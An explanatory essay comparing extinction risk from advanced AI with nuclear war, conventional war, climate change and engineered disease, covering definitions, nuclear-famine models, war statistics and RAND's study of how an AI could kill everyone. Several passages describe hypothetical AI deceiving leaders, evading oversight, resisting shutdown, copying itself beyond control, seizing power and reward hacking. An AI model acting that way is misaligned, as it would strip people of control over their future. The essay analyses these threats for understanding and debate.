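# How the existential risk from advanced AI compares with war, climate change and other human-made threats

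## What is being compared, and what "comparable" can mean

Hundreds of AI researchers, company executives and other public figures signed the non-profit Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", along with tackling nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), head the list of signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies, signed too. Experts on other threats also signed, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction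 Statement Press Release* (2023).

The headline of that release went further than the sentence the signatories had agreed to. It described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size, while the sentence ranks AI by priority. The sentence contains no probability, death toll or date, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* remarked at the time on how little detail it gave about what the risks were. The brevity was partly deliberate. The Center wanted to make it easier for people to voice worries about the most severe risks, and each figure added to the text would presumably have put off some signatories.

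Experts disagree about whether AI belongs among these threats. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some researchers find human extinction from AI plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people will detect dangerous behaviour and stop it in time. This disagreement is substantive, but people also talk past each other because "catastrophe", "AI risk" and "comparable" each have several meanings.

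### Existential and global catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control over its own future. An asteroid that killed everyone would be one, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. The usual version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), and permanence is the most important part of it. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. In *Existential Risk* (2013), he specified *premature* extinction. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this qualification matters because humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only in the heat death of the universe, so extinction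 as such cannot be the catastrophe.

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity but from which recovery is possible, such as a nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the others able to rebuild. The size of that share is a matter of convention. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its organisers set the threshold at more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, or about 800 million people today. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds it unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet that threshold, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

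Other works use the same terms for much smaller events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, less than a hundredth of the tournament's figure. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use 10%, but they count people *affected*, not just those killed. Their examples include the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of the world's population at the time. A figure for "catastrophic AI risk" therefore means very little without the threshold behind it.

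It is tempting to treat an existential catastrophe as a global catastrophe with more deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show why that fails. They distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all real influence over their future and any means of regaining it. A healthy population of billions could be in that last position. Meanwhile a disaster with an appalling death toll could leave survivors who rebuild. Their accounting separates two routes:

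P(existential catastrophe) = P(global catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without a global one)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome once the global catastrophe has happened. For war and disease, the first term accounts for nearly all of the risk. For AI, the second term might matter a good deal, because people could hand over one decision after another, without any disaster, until they had no way to take them back.

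### Goals, control and misuse

*Goal-directed AI* plans and acts over many steps to bring about some outcome. For example, a system told to cut an airline's fuel bill might study the routes, rewrite the schedule, check the savings and try again. "Goal" here means the outcome the system's actions tend towards, and does not imply consciousness or malice.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot, which matched the intended goal only as long as the coin stayed there.

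*Controllable AI* is an AI system that people can reliably direct, correct and shut down. For example, a controllable warehouse planner halts when its manager tells it to and follows her new instructions the next morning. Controllability differs from alignment, though the two are often confused. The coin-chasing agent was misaligned, but the researchers could still switch it off. A controllable system can also do enormous harm if the people controlling it want to cause harm.

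That last case is *misuse*, meaning harm that people cause using an AI system that does what they ask. For example, a terrorist group might get a model's help in growing a dangerous virus.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which no one can direct, correct or stop an AI system that matters. An example would be a system that has copied itself onto servers in a dozen countries and keeps running after its developer orders a shutdown. This is the least settled of the terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition and found none. In aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft strays from its flight path. The definition in a US Senate bill they quote covers any AI system that pursues unintended goals, which on a literal reading would include the coin-chasing agent. They propose three degrees: "deviation", which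 does some harm and is easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The probability of "loss of control" could be close to certainty if the term includes deviation, and tiny if it means only the strict kind. Loss of control is an existential catastrophe only if it is lasting and so wide that humanity can no longer decide its own future.

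### Four meanings of "comparable"

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one threat has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and another, a war, has a 40% chance of killing 200 million. Someone who asks whether these threats are comparable might want to know whether their worst cases are equally bad, whether they are equally likely, whether their *expected harm* (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) is equal, or whether they deserve equal attention and money.

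| Sense of "comparable" | Extinction threat | War |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 8 billion deaths | 200 million deaths |
| Probability | 1% | 40% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Expected deaths averted by the same spending | 8 million, if it cuts 1% to 0.9% | 2 million, if it cuts 40% to 39% |

The two threats match only in the row for expected deaths, because the extinction threat would kill forty times as many people but the war is forty times as likely. The war would not cause extinction, and its 200 million deaths, or 2.5% of humanity, would be too few to count as a global catastrophe under the tournament's rule.

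The last row depends on how much anyone can do about each threat, which the other three rows leave out. With the invented effects in the table, the same money averts four times as many expected deaths when spent on the extinction threat as when spent on the war. If diplomats had a reliable way to cut the probability of the war from 40% to 30%, the same money would avert 20 million expected deaths, more than it would if spent on the extinction threat. The 2023 signatories used this fourth sense of "comparable". Their claim could be true even if AI matched nuclear war in none of the other three.

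Many people treat expected harm as the main measure of a threat. It gives every life the same weight and lets a planner add up many threats in one unit. But engineers who assess nuclear reactors have long been wary of it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) called "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely mishap. The paper argued that a "single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk, and preferred a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. On such a curve the two threats look very different. The chance of more than 100 million deaths is 1% for the extinction threat and 40% for the war, while the chance of more than a billion deaths is still 1% for the extinction threat but zero for the war.

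There are no past cases from which to calculate how often advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick treat the probability of an event that has never happened as a degree of belief, which they calibrate against a lottery. Giving an event a 1% probability means being as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 10 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

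### Three choices to make before any ranking

An assessor must first choose which outcome to compare. Deaths can be counted, the record for wars and epidemics is long, and using death tolls keeps the people killed by ordinary disasters in view when the horror of extinction might crowd them out. Extinction gives a sharper line (the tournament's organisers set it at fewer than 5,000 people left alive) and fits the wording of the 2023 statement, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment. Existential catastrophe includes disempowerment, but someone then has to judge which forms of human influence matter and whose interests count, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, the data scientist Sebastian Benthall (2026) scornfully asks what could possibly be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is one answer, but his complaint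 has force against anyone who attaches a number to the phrase without defining it. The choice of outcome greatly affects the estimates. According to the announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the tournament's report, the median superforecaster put catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and extinction at 1%.

Changing only the time horizon can reverse a ranking. Suppose one threat has a steady 0.1% chance of striking each year, and another has a 5% chance of striking in the coming decade and none afterwards, as might happen if a new technology were dangerous only until people learned to handle it. Over ten years, the steady threat has about a 1% chance of striking, so the new technology is about five times as likely to strike. Over a century, the steady threat's chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is nearly twice that of the new technology. A short horizon suits governments setting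 budgets, and people can check short-range forecasts sooner. A long horizon better accounts for slow harms such as climate change, and for technology that does not exist yet. An unlimited horizon is useless, for the reason Greaves gives.

If a terrorist group misuses AI to make a virus, the risk could be counted under AI or under engineered disease. Benthall would count it under disease. He argues that the hazard is the virus, and that if such a virus is feasible at all, someone would have made it a little later without AI, so the remedy is public health and rules against making viruses. This argument is good over a century but much weaker over five years, because "a little later" may fall outside the period and because a delay gives vaccine makers time to prepare. The reason to count misuse as AI risk is practical, since someone deciding how strictly to regulate AI needs to know everything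 that regulation would prevent, including viruses that nobody could have made without AI.

The risk from engineered viruses made with AI's help can reasonably be counted under either AI or disease, but the choice can change which of the two ranks higher. Suppose AI with unintended goals carries a 2% risk and engineered disease a 3% risk, half of which exists only because of AI. Counting that half under disease makes disease the larger risk, at 3% to 2%. Counting it under AI makes AI the larger risk, at 3.5% to 1.5%. The total is 5% either way. If specialists in AI and in disease both include it, adding their estimates gives 6.5%, because the shared 1.5% is counted twice.

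### Comparing an extinction risk with a death toll

The most common mistake is to compare one threat's extinction risk with another's death toll. The 2023 statement makes this easy because it names an outcome for AI (extinction) but none for pandemics or nuclear war. Readers supply those outcomes themselves, and for nuclear war they usually think of the number of dead.

With the invented threats above, the mistake can support either side. One person might argue that 200 million deaths are trivial beside the end of humanity, ignoring that the latter has a 1% chance of happening. Another might argue that a 40% chance of mass death outweighs a 1% chance of anything, even the deaths of 8 billion people. A sign of the mistake is a comparison between a percentage and a death toll, or between the percentages for two different outcomes.

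The solution is to ask both questions about both threats. For the war's extinction risk, we need to estimate how often such a war would lead to human extinction. If the answer is one time in a thousand, the war's extinction risk is 40% × 0.1%, or 0.04%, and AI's 1% risk is 25 times as high. Expected deaths are nearly equal, at 80 million for AI and about 83 million for the war, which includes roughly 3 million from the war's small chance of killing everyone. Both comparisons are correct, and which one matters more to a person depends on whether they care mainly about humanity's survival or about the number of lives lost.

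The harm from real threats isn't given in round numbers, so the assessor next has to find out how much harm war, climate change, engineered disease and AI could each do. For AI, this involves separately testing the argument that a system with its own goals would be dangerous and the argument that a capable system is safe as long as people can control it. Explanations of why people fight each other should be kept separate from both arguments, because they concern human conflict whether or not AI is involved. The assessor then turns to the probabilities, puts all the threats on a common scale, and finally considers the question the signatories raised, which is how much priority AI should get.

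## How much harm war, climate change, engineered disease and AI could each do

Comparing these threats requires estimating how many people each could kill and whether it would keep killing until nobody was left. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, counts climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered biology and AI among the plausible causes of human extinction. The evidence on these threats is very uneven. Researchers have computer models of nuclear famine, two centuries of records on conventional war, and plenty of models and records on climate. For engineered disease and AI they have mostly scenarios, so any figure for those two is less certain than it looks.

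### Nuclear war

A nuclear weapon kills first by heat, blast and radiation. The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year, and no country has used one in war since. The larger danger today comes from the huge amounts of soot that burning cities would produce. Very intense fires might lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground, and harvests would fail even in countries that nobody had bombed. Scientists who modelled this in the early 1980s called it *nuclear winter*.

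In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists estimated how many people would starve after six possible nuclear wars. The wars ranged from one in which India and Pakistan used 100 small weapons to one between Russia and the United States and its allies, with 4,400 larger weapons. The team assigned each war a quantity of soot and used a climate model to calculate the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight. They then used those results in a crop model and a fishery model to calculate how many calories each country could produce.

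The estimated death toll depends as much on how they counted deaths as on the physics. They assumed that people eat all the stored food in the first year, that countries stop trading food, and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country then gives a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its people as it can, and that everyone else gets no food and starves by the end of the second year.

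| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Starved by end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

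In the largest war, the calories from crops fall by about 90% and the world's croplands cool by nearly 15 °C. For comparison, the planet as a whole was about 5 °C cooler in the last ice age than it is now. In every row, famine kills many times more people than the bombs do, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war.

These tolls depend heavily on what the survivors do. With 47 million tonnes of soot, all 2.5 billion deaths could in principle be avoided, because the world would still grow enough food for everyone if people ate the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across borders. With 150 million tonnes, there would be too little food even if it were shared perfectly. The estimates also exclude changes that farmers might make, such as switching to hardier crops, which would lower the toll. They exclude shortages of fuel and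 fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, which would raise it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* adds that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from any blast.

The bigger dispute is over how much soot would rise high into the atmosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the literature largely agrees that a lot of soot at that height would cool the whole planet, but that studies conflict over the amount. Modellers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design US nuclear weapons, generally do not. On one rough conversion to a common basis, a Los Alamos group's figures imply about seventy times less soot in the stratosphere per kiloton than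 a university group's. If the lower figure held for a war between the United States and Russia, the 150 million tonnes of soot would shrink to about 2 million, less than half the smallest case in the table, and most of the 5.3 billion famine deaths would not occur.

Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and it rose further, and it lasted for months. This supports the university modellers' account of how soot rises. The fires are weaker evidence of how much soot burning cities would produce, because they put up at most 20,000 tonnes and a forest burns differently from a city of concrete and steel.

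Ross, who is openly critical of the weapons laboratories, thinks institutional interest explains much of the split. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that relies on being able to strike first, which makes little sense if even a successful first strike would starve the attacker. He also grants that neither camp has been politically neutral and that many of the uncertainties are real. An employer's interests are a good reason to check a modeller's work, but they aren't evidence of how a modern city burns.

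The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and largely avoided ranking one camp's studies above the other's. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and what they emit, and in how ecosystems, economies and people would respond. It recommended that future studies examine smaller wars. The largest it proposed has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the worst famine case, partly because the committee thought a country would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

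The figure of five billion deaths therefore assumes a very large war, cities that produce a great deal of soot, and a collapse in the food trade. Even that doesn't look like extinction, because some places would cope. In the 150-million-tonne case, Australians would eat better than people almost anywhere else, because wheat would supply about half their calories once trade stopped, and spring wheat there grows nearly as well as before or better in the model. New Zealanders would also suffer less than most. The modellers expected refugees to head for both countries, which would make life there harder.

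### Conventional war

Wars without nuclear weapons kill through fighting and through the hunger, disease and massacres that come with it. The Second World War killed some 70 to 85 million people, about 3% of the world's population at the time. The same share of today's population would be roughly 250 million people.

A future war could be larger than that. The sizes of wars follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most cases are small and a few are so large that they account for most of the total. A long run of small wars is therefore little help in predicting how large the next big one might be.

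The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only deaths in battle. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fit a simple formula called a power law:

P(a war kills at least x) ∝ x^(−0.53)

Because the exponent is small, the probability falls slowly as wars get larger. Doubling x multiplies the probability by 2^(−0.53), or 0.69. So under this formula, a war that had already become as deadly as the Second World War would have a 69% chance of becoming at least twice as deadly, and a 30% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly.

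The formula gives absurd results for extreme death tolls. It gives that same war nearly a 4% chance of causing 500 times as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about 8.3 billion, roughly everyone alive. At some smaller death toll, the probability must start falling faster than the formula predicts, but we can't tell where from the data because the Second World War is the largest war in it.

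The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was similarly pessimistic in *Only the Dead* (2019), which found no good evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began. Others, most famously the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the absence of a world war since 1945 reflects a real change in how states behave. Clauset responds that this period would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could distinguish it from luck using the record of wars. Pinker could still be right, since he also points to trade, democracy and changed attitudes, but counting wars can't yet confirm his view.

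A war about eleven times as deadly as the Second World War would pass the forecasting tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe if the deaths came fast enough. Extinction is much harder to reach, because fighting on that scale needs armies, factories and food, all of which the war itself destroys, and the winning side has reason to stop once the enemy gives up. Bostrom calls conventional world war "endurable", which seems right for the fighting itself. The best reason to regard a third world war as an existential threat is that it might not stay conventional.

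### Climate change

A warmer climate kills people through heat, failed harvests, floods, storms and disease. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that the average global temperature in 2024 was about 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, though the long-term average, which smooths out unusual years, is closer to 1.4 °C. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under the policies then in force.

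Estimates of deaths from climate change depend heavily on which causes they include. The World Health Organization projects about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. The economist Daniel Bressler, in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1 °C. That is about 1% of the people alive today, spread over eighty years. He counted only deaths caused directly by temperature, so the figure excludes deaths from famine, flood or war.

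*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. Warming could exceed the central forecasts if the climate proves more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected, or if thawing ground and dying forests release more of it. One harm could also lead to another, as when a failed harvest sets off a price shock, then a government's collapse, then a war. On one high-emissions path, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. The affected areas include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The paper argues that nobody can responsibly dismiss the worst outcomes without studying them, and that a damaged climate might stop people recovering from some other disaster, but it doesn't predict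 extinction.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in the same journal that overstating catastrophe is also dangerous, and that climate research already relies heavily on emissions scenarios that now look implausibly high. Both complaints can be true, since researchers may study too many scenarios that assume far too much coal use and too few in which moderate warming sets off a war.

Most assessments of climate change project harm well short of human extinction, because warming is slow and uneven. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, in *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress* (2010), calculated how much warming would make places too hot and humid for a resting person in the shade to shed enough body heat to survive. They found that this would begin in small areas at about 7 °C of warming and cover the places where most people now live at 11 to 12 °C. Warming on that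 scale would leave the tropics largely empty, but it would take a very long time to arrive, and the far north and south would remain habitable. Ordinary warming could kill everyone only if the conflicts and famines it caused reached those regions too.

### Engineered disease

The influenza of 1918 may have killed more people than the Second World War, and the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Deliberate attacks with pathogens have so far killed very few people by comparison. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. An accidental leak from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66.

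Natural epidemics may be a poor guide to the harm an engineered disease could do. Natural selection doesn't favor diseases for killing as many people as possible, but an attacker could design one to do that. There is no agreed model of the worst case, and publishing a detailed one would be unwise. Distance is the main obstacle to even a terrible pandemic killing everyone, because infected people would have to reach islands, research stations and remote villages, which can shut themselves off.

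### If an AI tried to kill everyone

No AI system has caused deaths on the scale of a war or an epidemic, so there is no record to extrapolate from. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts experts' worries into misuse and loss of control. For loss of control, current systems would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, although Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The next question is whether a capable system could cause human extinction if it aimed to. Whether one would ever have that aim is a separate question.

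*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the think tank RAND, examines whether AI could cause complete human extinction, leaving aside lesser harms. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, who was a sceptic, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would refute it. The team looked at how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

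Nuclear weapons seemed the least likely of the three to wipe out humanity. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered a government that gives AI a role in launch decisions, an AI that deceives leaders into launching, and an AI that takes control of the weapons without permission. Vermeer explains that even an AI that fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that probably killed off the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. This agrees with the famine modelling, in which even the worst case leaves many people alive.

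The team could neither show that pathogens were a likely route to extinction nor rule them out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. The team thought an attack could probably be made more lethal than that, but an AI would then have to find and kill people in communities that had cut themselves off.

The surprising result was for climate change. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would heat the Earth until nowhere was habitable. The RAND team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis,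 though they added that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental". Someone would have to run a vast chemical industry for years, either without inspectors noticing or without anyone being able to stop it, and whether an AI could do that remains an open question.

From these cases the team drew up four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or weapons;
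- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last of these is necessary because today's AI depends on power stations, cooling systems and replacement parts, all of which need workers. An AI that killed most of humanity too early would lose its electricity before it could kill the rest. According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked even one of the four would fail, but developers might plausibly create one with all four, even unintentionally. He also concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

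*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, makes the strongest criticism of the study. It points out that the team gave no reason why a very capable AI would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argues that the team got the order of events wrong, because conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had won control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over anything that followed, and could make people do the work.

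A reader replied under the Observatory's post that this changes the question, since RAND had asked about killing and the Observatory was writing about control. That seems a fair defence of what RAND set out to do, but it doesn't justify the reassurance that readers may take from the study, because three of the four requirements become much easier to meet once an AI is in charge. The AI would no longer need to hide, it would already have the factories, and people could maintain the machines for as long as it needed them to. However, Rotterdam is a weaker example than the Observatory suggests, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded them, and outside powers drove that army out five years later. A worldwide AI takeover would have no outside powers to reverse it, but it would also have to begin without an army.

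Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI could overpower people without being far cleverer than they are. Systems with roughly human abilities might come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. This makes it easier to picture how AI could begin to take control, but the argument depends mostly on whether the systems would act together against people.

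RAND's claim about accidents is also limited. Making and releasing enough gas to overheat the planet would take deliberate effort, but people have driven many species to extinction without intending to, mostly by taking their land. An AI-run economy that gradually used up the things people need would be more like those extinctions, but the three scenarios did not test that possibility.

### Ng's complaint that nobody has shown a path

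Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, took a different view from RAND. In June 2023, he wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and promised to talk to people who thought it did. He described their arguments that autumn in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some worried that a person could use AI to make a biological weapon, others that an AI could wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". In his view, they amounted to the claim that it could happen, which he could no more disprove than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy us.

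The complaint is a strong one. Someone who claims that a bridge will collapse should be able to say which part will fail. A warning that fits any evidence gives engineers nothing to fix. Ng added that such warnings do harm by scaring students away from the field and encouraging bad laws.

People who take the risk seriously often reply with an analogy to chess. A club player facing the world champion can't say which moves will beat him, but he should still expect to lose. Similarly, our failure to think of how a much more capable AI would defeat us is weak evidence that it couldn't, because it might find ways that we can't. The analogy shows that an unforeseen path isn't necessarily improbable, but it doesn't show that such a path is probable. The club player knows from thousands of recorded games that the champion is stronger, and he knows that the champion is trying to win. People dispute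 both whether AI will be that much more capable than us and whether it would try to defeat us.

Ng's claim that every account is vague no longer holds, because RAND's climate scenario includes a mechanism and a tonnage. The scenario is still vague about how an AI would get the means and keep people from stopping it. The comparison with aliens also seems hasty. Nobody has evidence that hostile aliens exist or are on their way, whereas companies are building more capable AI systems now, and people can test those systems for deception, planning and several of the other abilities on RAND's list.

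### From billions to everyone

A threat that could kill billions is easy to confuse with one that could kill everyone. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), a joint appeal by the editors of medical journals, moves in a single sentence from a nuclear winter that could kill 5 to 6 billion people to one "threatening the survival of humanity". Its case for preventing nuclear war is overwhelming even without the claim about human survival.

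The famine figures show how large the step to extinction is. The modellers used the 2010 population of the countries they covered, which was 6.7 billion. If 5.3 billion starve and 360 million are killed directly, about 1 billion people are left, or roughly one in seven. To reach 5,000, the tournament's line for extinction, that remaining population would have to be divided by 200,000. Besides being larger, this second reduction would be harder because the survivors would be those with the best land, the most food stored or the greatest distance from everyone else.

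It is a mistake to infer extinction from a death toll without explaining what would happen to the last survivors. Anyone who claims that nuclear war would cause extinction has to explain what would kill those survivors, perhaps a cold so long that even Australian farming fails, or a second disaster. The same test applies to AI. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 7 billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would leave more than a billion alive.

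A threat can be existential even if some people would survive it. The RAND team warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so humanity could die out later even if enough people survived at first. They also thought an attacker might combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons on the places that a disease had missed. And the survivors might never manage to rebuild, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

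### The threats side by side

| Threat | How it kills | Worst modelled toll | Time to unfold | Reversibility | Can it adapt to countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Blast and fire, then soot, cooling and famine | 5.3 billion by famine, 360 million directly | Days for the blasts, about two years for the famine toll | Climate recovers after a decade or more; recovery of society uncertain | Commanders can; the soot cannot |
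| Conventional war | Fighting, hunger, disease, massacre | No agreed ceiling; the death rate of 1939–45 would now mean about 250 million | Years | Societies have rebuilt after every past war | Yes, on all sides |
| Climate change | Heat, hunger, floods, disease, perhaps conflict | 83 million by 2100 at 4.1 °C, from temperature alone | Decades to centuries | Warming lasts for centuries | No |
| Engineered disease | Infection | No agreed model; RAND could not rule out extinction | Months to years | Recovery possible if enough people survive | The disease can evolve, and attackers can change plans |
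| AI aiming at extinction | Any of the above, or something unforeseen | Everyone, if it could carry out RAND's climate scenario | Unknown | None if it succeeds | Yes, by planning |

Some entries for toll are more reliable than others. The nuclear famine entry comes from a detailed model, but one of the model's inputs is disputed. The input to Bressler's climate figure is better understood, but the figure leaves out most of the ways climate change might become catastrophic. The AI entry is not based on any estimate of whether an AI could do what the scenario requires, so it would be a mistake to rank AI first because of that entry.

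The best reason for thinking that AI could kill everyone, when the other threats probably couldn't, is that it could deliberately work around people's defences. Soot spreads where the wind takes it, so remote islanders would probably survive a nuclear winter, and a country that builds a sea wall isn't facing an opponent that will try to get past it. Human enemies do try to get past defences, but they need to eat and sleep, and they usually want something that they could get by negotiating. An AI of the kind RAND imagined would study each defence and plan around it, and it could keep trying to kill the last few thousand survivors. This argument depends entirely on the AI having the goal of killing everyone.

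## Checking the argument that AI with its own goals would be dangerous

People who worry about AI are generally more concerned about a very capable system with a goal its makers did not intend than about one built to kill everyone, which few of them expect. The system they worry about could reach its goal more easily by taking power away from people. As a result, people might die or permanently lose control of their future, even though the system was aiming at neither.

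The argument has six premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are more capable than they are.
2. Some of these systems will plan and pursue goals.
3. Some of those goals will be ones that nobody intended.
4. Such goals will favour gaining power and avoiding correction.
5. People will fail to correct the systems in time.
6. The result will be an existential catastrophe.

### What each premise needs

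The best-known version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its premise about capability requires only that AI outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of a new model's abilities and safety tests, describes a system that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This makes it harder to reject the premise, as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022).

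The premise about planning depends on whether useful work requires planning. Running a long research project seems to require it, but Carlsmith left a 20% chance that collections of specialised tools would do most such work without any of them planning in the relevant sense. The philosopher Adam Bales questions whether advanced AI would maximise anything in the way decision theory describes, and some researchers hope to build AI that has no goals. Meanwhile, developers are building systems that work alone for longer. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet sustain the autonomous operation that a loss of control would require. Anthropic has since described security exercises in which its Claude models worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, still far short of the months or years that a takeover might need.

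Developers don't write a modern system's goals line by line. They reward behaviour in training and get whatever tendencies produce it, which can include unintended goals. The coin-chasing agent learned the wrong lesson from a sensible reward, but the reward itself can also be flawed. In one experiment, an agent earned more reward the fewer dry tomatoes it saw, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Failures like these are common and mostly harmless. The premise concerns a rarer case, in which a system has seriously unintended goals but looks good enough for someone to release. Carlsmith thought this less likely than not, partly because he expected ordinary testing to catch many of the problems.

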